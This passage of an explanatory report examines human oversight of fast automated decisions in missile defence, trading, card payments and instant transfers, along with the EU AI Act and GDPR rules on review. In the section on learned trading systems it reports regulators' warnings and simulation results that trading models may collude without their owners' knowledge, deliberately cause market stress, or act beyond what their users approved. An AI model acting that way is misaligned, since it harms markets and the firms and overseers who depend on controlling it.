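Supporters of the exception argue that waiting for approval can mean certain death for the people under attack. An incoming missile is also unusually easy to recognise, because few harmless objects fly towards a warship at 300 metres per second. The weapon covers a small area around the people it protects and destroys threats already heading towards them. The US Navy has had automatic guns of this kind, called Phalanx, on its ships since about 1980.

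Leaving the decision to people is not necessarily safer. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The crew decided to fire after a few minutes under great stress.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects to autonomous weapons in general because the person who activates one does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. It would permit others only against military objects, in places without civilians, for a limited period and with a person able to intervene in time. Missile defence on a warship at sea could meet those conditions, so the ICRC's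 position and the American exception partly overlap.

They differ over supervision. The directive calls a system operator-supervised if its design lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it sets no minimum time for this, so a system that gives its operator four seconds could qualify. Defenders of the exception can reply that the operator can still switch the weapon off after a first mistake, as with the trading software, but that does not protect the first aircraft fired on by mistake.

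Limiting the weapon to materiel targets also protects people less than it seems to. The limit restricts only what the weapon is meant to hit, and the Patriots were meant to hit missiles. It would not have saved the three airmen, because the Patriots misclassified their aircraft as missiles.

Human Rights Watch and other groups in the Stop Killer Robots campaign want a treaty that requires meaningful human control. They also worry that permission for a few urgent cases will spread, and American policy gives them some reason to. The 2012 exception covered the defence of people, but according to an expert cited by Breaking Defense, the 2023 version extended it to uncrewed vehicles. The time pressure is the same for these vehicles, but a late decision may mean losing only a machine, so the argument from saving lives applies only when the vehicle is protecting someone.

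In April 2026 the Pentagon also revised its general doctrine for choosing targets, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the new text, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and cites the speed of future warfare as a reason to consider fully autonomous ones. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Speed is a poor argument for using such systems outside defence, because an attacker, unlike a defender, can usually choose when to strike.

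The number of innocent objects flying through the area while a weapon is on automatic would be a better test than whether the weapon is used for offence or defence. There may be hardly any near a warship in wartime, but Kuwait had thousands of friendly flights, and a city has airliners, police helicopters and children's drones. A commander could keep a system in semi-automatic mode and switch to automatic only once a mass attack begins. The first salvo might arrive before anyone changes the mode, so this works best where radar gives early warning.

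The exception also covers weapons with a learned component, on the same terms as fixed-rule weapons such as Phalanx. It relies on testing before use and monitoring afterwards, and the monitoring may be patchy. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons. Three of the 10 did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

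## Trading and payments

Trading software leaves people even less time to review a decision than a missile does, though its mistakes lose money rather than lives. One program can send more than 1,000 orders a second. If a person took ten seconds to review each order, the firm would need more than 10,000 reviewers working without a break, and the price would have changed before any of them finished. Instead of approving each order, people set limits beforehand, software checks every order against them, and people monitor the overall flow.

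### From the trading program to the exchange

Most investors reach an exchange through a broker. Some American brokers used to let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name, without any checks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which announced the rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

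Under the rule, a broker's systems must stop orders that look wrong or exceed a preset credit or capital limit before they reach the exchange. Suppose a program wants to buy 5,000 shares at $20.40 when the market price is $20:

| Check | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,000 shares | 5,000 shares | Pass |
| Value | $250,000 | $102,000 | Pass |
| Price | Within 5% of the market | 2% above | Pass |
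| Repetition | 10 identical orders a second | 3 | Pass |
| Total exposure, including orders still waiting | $10 million | $9.95 million before, $10.05 million after | Block |

The order looks harmless by itself, and only the last check stops it. These checks follow fixed rules, even if the trading program contains a learned component. They are a form of run-time assurance with an unusually simple backup. The broker does not send the order, and a firm can usually do without one trade.

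The SEC lets each broker set the size of its own limits. It requires the broker to keep direct control of the checks, with a few exceptions, and the chief executive to certify every year that the checks comply. A broker can still set a limit so high that it almost never blocks anything.

### The European standard

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) says more about what people must do. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU.

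| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before a program starts trading | Someone designated by senior management authorises it, and the firm limits its prices, order values, order numbers, positions and trading venues |
| Before each order | Software checks the price, value, size and number of messages |
| After a set number of repeated executions | The system disables itself until a designated employee turns it back on |
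| During trading | The trader in charge and independent risk staff both monitor it, with alerts within five seconds |
| In an emergency | The firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, which the regulation calls kill functionality |

The companion standard for exchanges, on EUR-Lex, also requires alerts within five seconds. At 1,000 orders a second, a program can send 5,000 orders before the alert appears and another 15,000 if the trader takes 15 seconds to respond. The regulation therefore also requires automatic limits.

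Another weakness of a kill function is that it cancels only orders that are still waiting, so the firm keeps whatever it has already bought or sold. The European Commission also requires firms to be able to shut down a program without disrupting the market, because other traders may depend on the program's orders.

If a check blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the risk department has to verify it and a designated person has to authorise it. The firm may override a block only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances.

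### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets.

| Time | Event |
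|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund group starts to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The futures price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | It falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses futures trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| About 2:45–3:00 | Many individual shares collapse and recover |

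The fund's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the fund had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

Volume was a poor measure of demand because high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 15 seconds before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200. At nine percent of volume, this trading alone would have made the program sell about 2,400 more contracts, though there were hardly any new buyers. The program followed its rule correctly, but the rule set no minimum price.

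Safeguards caused the second part of the crash. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after sudden price moves so that people could assess the situation, and these pauses began at about the same time. Some firms withdrew from the market altogether. Others traded by hand, but their staff could follow only some of the shares because volume had risen almost tenfold.

With few real buyers left, some sell orders matched one-cent bids that firms had entered only because they were required to quote a price. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) counts more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before. A pause that protects one firm can harm the market if every firm pauses at once while trading continues.

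The exchanges cancelled those 20,000 trades that evening. Cancelling trades is a way to review them afterwards, but uncertainty about which trades will be cancelled can keep buyers away during a crash. Suppose a trader buys a $40 share for $10 and sells it for $38 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold a share they don't own. After the crash, the SEC and the exchanges set clearer rules on which trades they would cancel.

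Later evidence complicated the official account of the crash. Duffy (2010), then chair of the group that owns the futures exchange, told the US Senate that the group's review had found no evidence of improper or illegal activity. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the same futures market. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed.

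### Knight Capital, 2012

In late July 2012, a technician at Knight Capital, a large American broker, installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the market. The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code used the same on/off signal that had once activated that function.

On 1 August, Knight received 212 customer orders that activated it. The function was supposed to stop when a customer's order was complete, but an earlier software change had broken its counter, so it kept sending orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares short (without owning them). Getting out of these positions cost more than $460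 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the trades accumulated, but nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second, too fast for any employee to enforce the limit by watching a screen. Knight's monitoring screen also did not display the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

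By contrast, people had plenty of time in the 89 minutes before the market opened. Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails naming the old function, starting at 8:01 am, but these messages were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC also concluded that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the event.

Once trading began, human intervention made the problem worse. Staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. They tried to diagnose the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. Knowing that something was badly wrong would have been enough reason to disconnect it first, but Knight had no procedure for when to do so.

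Rule 15c3-5 had applied to Knight for about a year. Knight's compliance department had listed the existing checks, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied with the rule, but it had not asked what would happen if the router that sent the orders malfunctioned. Knight checked orders entering the router but had no adequate check on the orders it sent out.

### Citigroup, 2022

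On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700. The bank's software stopped most of the mistaken order.

The trader checked the total, but in a field that relied on a price feed that was down that morning. The software used −1 in place of the missing price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

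At 8:56 am a window appeared with 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The Bank of England's *Final Notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* states that 65 of the warnings reported hard blocks, which no trader could override. The rest were soft blocks, all of which the trader dismissed with one click. Another window then gave the total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

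The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, traces what happened to the order:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader created | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended by other automatic checks during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

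A European share index fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and two British regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

The trader was given 711 warnings to review, but reading them at two seconds each would have taken 24 minutes. A single line with the total value would have been more useful, but the warning meant to provide it showed instead that the total was unavailable because market data was missing. By the time the correct total appeared, the trader had already dismissed hundreds of warnings and probably read this one no more carefully than the others.

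Human monitoring also failed. Within six seconds of the order reaching the trading system, the software generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for them was on leave and had handed over to a desk that dealt mainly with outside clients. That desk noticed the market falling and phoned around to find out why, but didn't connect the fall to Citigroup. A second monitoring team saw only eight of the alerts because its system filtered out the others. The team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

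The trader noticed the problem at 9:07 and cancelled the order at 9:10:30, after several attempts. If the sales proceeded at a steady rate, stopping them after one minute would have limited them to about $100 million. The five-second alert deadline does not help if nobody who sees the alert knows to act on it.

A hard block on the total value would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the London desk added one, set at $4 billion, eleven days after the incident. This limit is 69 times what the trader intended to sell, so an order fifty times too large would still pass. Citigroup also cut the hard limit for each share from $2 billion to $250 million. A tighter limit would catch more mistakes but would also block some genuine large orders, which someone would then have to review.

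### Price bands and market halts

Exchanges also stop trading for a while when prices move too fast. These halts create time for people instead of asking them to react faster. In the United States, the LULD Plan (short for "limit up, limit down") sets price bands for individual shares, and Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) lists the thresholds for the whole market:

| Device | Trigger | Pause |
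|---|---|---|
| Price band, large company | 5% from the average price of the last five minutes | 5 minutes, after 15 seconds at the limit |
| Price band, smaller company | 10% from the same average | The same |
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous day's close | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | Down 13% | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | Down 20% | Rest of the day |

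The percentages for single shares apply to shares priced above $3, and those for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. A market fall that reaches either of the first two market-wide levels does not stop trading after 3:25 pm.

Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $25 over the last five minutes, so the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. A broker mistakenly sends an order to sell 100,000 shares at any price. Buyers take some of them at $24.80, $24.30 and so on down to $23.75, where the selling stops. If buyers take the remaining shares or the broker cancels the order within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise trading stops for five minutes, and the exchange can extend the halt by another five. The broker loses at most $1.25 a share, or $125,000, and has time to find the mistake.

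Trading programs can respond within fifteen seconds, and so can a person who is already watching. Citigroup's monitoring staff needed to phone the trader, which can be done in five minutes.

Because the band follows the average price, it does not stop a steady decline. If a share falls by 1% every minute, the five-minute average is only about 2.5% above the current price, so the share never reaches the 5% limit, even though it loses 26% in half an hour. If the whole market falls like this, the market-wide thresholds will halt trading, because they are measured from the previous day's close. In 2010 the lowest of those thresholds was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the flash crash stopped just short of it. Today's 7% threshold would have halted trading that afternoon.

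### Do halts calm markets?

The five-second pause in 2010 appears to have worked. According to Duffy, the futures contract reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 within three minutes, a gain of almost 4%. FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee* adds that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. Five seconds is too short for most people to understand a market crash, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting programs reset and new orders arrive. The price might have recovered without the pause.

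Halts can also cause the selling they are meant to stop. A trader who expects a halt may sell now for fear of being unable to sell later, which pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. In a theoretical model published in 2024, Hui Chen and colleagues found that a market-wide halt can lower prices and make them more volatile near the threshold.

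On 1 January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall in its main share index and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January. On 7 January, it reached the second limit within about two minutes of trading resuming, and the whole session included less than 15 minutes of trading. Regulators suspended the system that night.

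The American thresholds are further apart, which gives traders less reason to rush after the first halt. In March 2020, as Covid spread, the US market reached the 7% threshold on four days but never the 13% one. On three of those days it closed below its level at the halt. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. However, its members had helped to design the system, and four halts are a small sample.

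Halting some securities while others trade can distort prices. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges imposed almost 1,300 halts on 471 shares and funds. Dealers normally keep the price of an exchange-traded fund close to the combined value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With some of those shares halted, dealers could not reliably calculate that value or protect themselves against price changes, and some funds traded far below what they were worth.

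The evidence therefore supports halting all linked products at once and setting thresholds well apart. It does not show that longer halts are better.

### Trading systems that learn

The programs at fault in 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules, as did the checks that stopped most of Citigroup's order. Trading firms also use machine learning to predict prices and decide how to split up large orders. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms might rely on similar models and sell at the same time in a crisis. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it, or learn to collude with other models without its owner's knowledge.

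Some evidence for collusion comes from simulations in which Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji let trading programs learn by trial and error in an artificial market. The programs learned to trade less aggressively against each other and so earned higher profits, though they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate. Real markets have more participants and change more often, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible but does not show that it is common.

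In December 2025 the US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or go beyond what their user intended. In January 2026 a committee of the British parliament criticised the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury for waiting to see what happens, and called for stress tests of an AI-driven market shock.

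Limits on price, size and exposure work the same way for a learned program as for any other, because they are checked against the order alone. They would have contained Knight's fault whatever its cause. But they would not detect collusion, in which every order can look normal, or a hundred firms each selling an acceptable amount. Only someone who sees the whole market can notice these, so market-wide surveillance and halts will matter more if learned systems become more common.

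Trading programs that keep learning are also harder to authorise. The European standard requires a designated person to approve each substantial update, but these programs change a little every day, and each change may be too small to need approval. A firm can avoid this problem by freezing the model between approved versions.

### What happens when someone pays by card

When a customer pays by card, the shop's bank sends the request through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the customer's bank, which has to answer while the customer waits. That bank checks whether the card is valid and the account has enough money or credit. It also estimates the chance of fraud, usually with both fixed rules and a machine-learning model.

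A fixed rule might decline a payment in Lima 20 minutes after the same card was used in a shop in Lyon. A model trained on past legitimate and fraudulent payments combines weaker signs, such as an unusual amount, a new device or several small payments in a row. Visa says its model examines about 500 features of a payment in roughly one millisecond, and Mastercard says its own takes under 50 milliseconds. A much slower system would delay customers at the checkout.

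A bank usually learns that it approved a fraudulent payment because the customer complains, but it may never learn that it declined a legitimate one if the customer just uses another card. A fraud model trained on the bank's records can therefore keep rejecting the same kind of legitimate payment. To find these errors, some banks ask customers to confirm suspicious payments or let a small random share of them through.

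### False declines and missed fraud

A bank should decline a payment if the expected loss from fraud exceeds the expected cost of turning away an honest customer:

chance of fraud × cost of missed fraud > (1 − chance of fraud) × cost of a false decline

Suppose that on a €100 payment, missed fraud costs the bank €120, including €20 for handling the complaint, and a false decline costs it €20 in lost income and goodwill. The bank should then decline the payment if the chance of fraud is above 20 / (20 + 120), or about 14%. If a false decline costs only €5, the threshold drops to 4%.

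The next table applies these costs to a million such payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The error rates are invented, but they follow the usual pattern: each further share of fraud caught brings more false declines.

| Fraud caught | Honest payments declined | Cost of missed fraud | Cost of false declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | €120,000 | €0 | €120,000 |
| 40% | 500 | €72,000 | €10,000 | €82,000 |
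| 60% | 2,000 | €48,000 | €40,000 | €88,000 |
| 80% | 10,000 | €24,000 | €200,000 | €224,000 |

The strictest setting catches the most fraud but costs more than having no check. In practice, thieves would soon discover a bank that had no check, and its fraud losses would rise. If a false decline costs €5, the 60% setting is the cheapest, at €58,000.

By declining a payment, a bank may give up less than a euro in earnings, while the shop loses a sale and the customer may be stranded at a petrol station. A bank that considers only its own losses will therefore decline too often. Data protection law can give customers a right to human review of automated decisions that seriously affect them.

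Banks have a third option besides approving and declining, which is to ask the customer to confirm the payment in an app or with a code. The customer then becomes the human in the loop, and unlike a bank employee, knows whether the payment is genuine. Suppose this stops 90% of fraud and makes 5% of honest customers give up. For a payment with a 5% chance of fraud, the expected costs are:

| Response | Expected cost |
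|---|---|
| Approve | €6.00 |
| Decline | €19.00 |
| Ask the customer | €1.55 |

With these figures, asking is the cheapest response whenever the chance of fraud is between about 1% and 61%.

Mistakes are also easier to correct than in most of the systems described so far. A declined customer can try again. Approving a payment only reserves the money, and the banks usually settle it a day or more later. Even after settlement, a cardholder can dispute the payment, typically for up to 120 days, and the card networks can take the money back from the shop's bank. EU law generally requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day and limits the customer's loss to €50 unless they were grossly negligent or dishonest. Banks can therefore let a learned component decide alone in milliseconds, even though it makes many errors.

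### Instant transfers

An instant bank transfer arrives within seconds, and the recipient can send the money on immediately. A thief can move it through several accounts before the victim has time to react. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but often there is none left to return.

Many of these frauds also already have a human in the loop, because the victim approves the payment after being deceived by someone posing as a bank, a builder or a new partner. Asking the victim to confirm the payment therefore protects them much less than it would if their card had been stolen. People click past warnings, as the trader at Citigroup did, and some fraudsters coach victims on how to answer the bank's questions.

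The EU and Britain have chosen different remedies:

| | EU instant transfers in euros | UK transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 10 seconds at most | Usually seconds |
| If the bank suspects fraud | It has to decide within the 10 seconds | It can hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order |
| Time for an employee to call the customer | None | Hours or days |

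The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires instant euro transfers to arrive within 10 seconds. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area that offer ordinary euro transfers have had to let customers send instant ones as well. Each payment has to pass through both banks and the system connecting them within the 10 seconds, so an employee has no time to review it.

The regulation compensates by moving checks earlier. Before the customer approves a transfer, the bank must compare the recipient's name with the account number and warn of a mismatch. Customers can set their own maximum for instant transfers. Banks also check their customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day instead of checking each instant transfer. Daily checks work for sanctions lists, which change slowly, but work less well for fraud because a thief can open an account and use it the same day.

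Since 30 October 2024, Britain has let banks delay suspicious payments made in pounds within the UK. The bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, and must establish them by the end of the business day after it receives the payment order. It must tell the customer about the delay and the reason for it, unless that would be unlawful, and pay any interest or charges the customer incurs because of the delay. The delay gives an employee time to investigate and the victim time to think or ask a relative, away from the fraudster's pressure.

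Suppose one in 20 held payments is a fraud, each payment is £2,000, and a phone call stops half of the frauds. Holding a payment saves £50 on average, but 19 honest customers wait for every fraud victim. A day's wait is a nuisance for most of them, but it could cost someone completing a house purchase far more than £50, so the longest delay worth imposing depends on what the payment is for.

How readily a bank holds a suspicious payment depends partly on who bears the loss from fraud. If the customer bears it, the bank saves money by letting the payment through. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Victims lost about £450 million to these scams in 2024. The rule gives the sending bank a reason to phone the customer and the receiving bank a reason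 to close accounts that thieves use.

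## What the law requires, permits and forbids

The trading and payment rules each cover one industry, but two European laws apply across industries. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates automated decisions about people, whatever technology makes them. Neither law contains a general duty to have a person approve an automated decision before it takes effect. Such duties exist only for particular decisions, most clearly those that rely on face recognition.

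### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. TCAS II, Auto GCAS and a broker's order limits therefore probably fall outside the definition, regardless of the damage they could do.

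Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are either safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, or systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring. The entry on credit scoring excludes software that detects financial fraud, so a bank's model for scoring card payments for fraud does not have to meet the oversight requirements. The Act does not apply at all to systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

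A gun detector in a European school could be high-risk under the EU AI Act, depending on what it does when it detects a gun. Annex III of the Act lists AI that dispatches police and other emergency services among its high-risk uses. Software that calls the police by itself would probably be high-risk, while the same software sending a picture to the school's security staff might not be.

### What an overseer must be able to do

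Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The maker either builds the necessary measures into the system, identifies measures for the customer to take, or does both. The wording in force since 27 July 2026, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that the people in charge must be able to do. Some of them are still possible when each decision takes a tenth of a second:

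| Ability that Article 14 requires | With a tenth of a second per decision |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Possible beforehand and over many decisions |
| Stay aware that they may rely on it too much | Possible, but no help with a single decision |
| Interpret its output correctly | Possible only afterwards |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | They can leave it off or reverse a result later, but cannot override it in time |
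| Interrupt it with a stop button or similar, so that it halts in a safe state | Possible, but this prevents only later actions |

An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its stop button has to transfer control to a pilot or to a simpler system that keeps it flying.

### Where Article 14 leaves room for fast decisions

Except for certain biometric matches, Article 14 does not require anyone to approve individual outputs. People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, which can mean a shift or a year. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and overseers need the five listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A manufacturer can therefore argue that a stop button for each action is not appropriate if nobody could press it in time.

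The law can also be read more strictly. Oversight must be effective, and its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a single action can kill someone within half a second, a button that takes a second to press neither prevents nor minimises that risk. Under this reading, the maker would have to give the overseer more time, restrict what the system may do, or stop selling it for that purpose.

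The looser reading fits the wording better. The article explicitly requires people to confirm some biometric matches before anyone acts on them, and that requirement would be unnecessary if the general rule already required approval in every case. But the looser reading does not help a manufacturer whose only safeguard is a button that nobody can press in time. The courts have not had to choose between the two readings, because these requirements do not apply yet.

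### Two people for a biometric match

Remote biometric identification means finding out who someone is by comparing their face or another physical feature with a database, usually at a distance and without their involvement. Under Article 14, an organisation may not act on such a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule does not cover passport gates, which only check whether travellers are who they claim to be.

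The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who defers to the first catches fewer errors. Suppose each reviewer confirms 5% of false matches. If they judge independently, both confirm only 0.25%. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision in half of cases and judges independently in the rest, both confirm about 2.6%.

The EU or a member state can by law exempt police, border control, migration and asylum authorities from the requirement for two checks if it considers that requirement disproportionate. These authorities are the most likely to detain someone because of a false match. Private companies that use face recognition, where data protection law allows it, have no such exemption.

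### Live face recognition by police

For police, the stricter limits are in Article 5, which prohibits certain uses of AI. It bans live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, except where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack
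- finding someone suspected of a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even for these purposes, a country must first pass a law that allows it. The police must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database, although in urgent cases they can register it after they start using it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*.

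A court or an independent authority must authorise each use beforehand. In an emergency, the police can start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the application is refused, the police must stop at once and delete the data and results. Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person, such as an arrest, based solely on the system's output. So even where a country has dropped the two-person check, one person still has to judge the match.

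The AI Act does not bind British police. If it did, the Metropolitan Police would need a much shorter watchlist for its London operations, because it also looks for people who merely have to obey court conditions, which is not one of the three permitted purposes.

### When the rules take effect

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the "Digital Omnibus". Its recitals cite delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason.

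| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on live biometric identification by police | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Article 14 for Annex III uses, such as face recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 for safety components of products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Older systems have more time to comply. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a face recognition system on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model to private customers without meeting Article 14, as long as it does not significantly change the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Article 5 applies from the start to a system that a police force buys in 2027, but the two-person check may not apply for almost three years, even in a country that makes no exception for police.

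### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 covers fixed rules as well as learned components. A bank that automatically closes an account has to comply whether a ten-line program or a neural network flagged it.

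An organisation can still let software decide alone in three cases: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The GDPR's recitals mention fraud monitoring as a purpose for which countries may pass such a law.

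One declined card payment will often be too minor for Article 22 to apply, because the customer can pay another way. Freezing someone's only bank account is much more likely to be covered.

### The SCHUFA ruling

A decision may still fall under Article 22 even if a person approves whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only an outline. It argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because the bank had made the decision.

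The EU court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The EU court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, the duty to explain the score would have fallen on the bank, which lacked the information to do so, instead of on SCHUFA, which had it.

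The ruling sets no percentage above which a human decision stops counting as human. It concerned a company that supplies scores to others, so it does not directly settle how carefully a bank's employee must check the output of the bank's own software. But European data protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and that a token review is not enough. An employee who confirms 200 account freezes an hour would struggle to meet that standard.

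### Police data and the British change

The GDPR does not cover police work on crimes, which falls under the Law Enforcement Directive. The directive requires EU countries to ban solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. The safeguards must include at least the right to human intervention. Consent is not an exception, which makes sense because a suspect can hardly refuse the police freely.

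Britain has moved away from the European approach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now generally take significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about them and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or biometric data used to identify people. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so organisations should not be able to avoid the safeguards by having someone approve decisions without considering them.

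British police can sometimes skip these safeguards, for example when telling a suspect about the decision would obstruct an investigation. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This review replaces the suspect's right to request one, but the automated decision can still take effect first.

### A right to later review is not a duty of prior review

A right to human intervention lets someone ask for a review after the software has decided, whereas a duty of prior review stops the decision from taking effect until a person has reviewed it. Article 22 can lead to either. If none of its exceptions applies, a person has to make the decision. If the contract or consent exception applies, the software can decide and the person affected can appeal.

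Suppose a bank's software freezes 10,000 accounts a year, 1,000 of them wrongly. Reviewers correct 90% of the wrong freezes they see, but only 40% of the customers whose accounts were wrongly frozen ask for a review. The bank then releases 360 of these accounts, and the other 640 customers get no remedy. If the same reviewers checked each case before the freeze, they would prevent 900 wrong freezes, but they would have to examine all 10,000 cases, and thieves could empty some accounts in the meantime.

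Later review can also be slow. The GDPR gives an organisation a month to respond to a request and lets it add two more for complicated cases. That may be tolerable for a refused loan, but a customer whose wages are in a frozen account needs an answer within days. Later review cannot undo the danger to someone whom armed police have confronted because of a false alert.

### The pilot's final authority

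In aviation, international rules give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. US regulations also make the pilot directly responsible for its operation and allow them to depart from flight rules as far as an emergency requires. The crew of the King Air in Colorado relied on this power when they left Autoland on.

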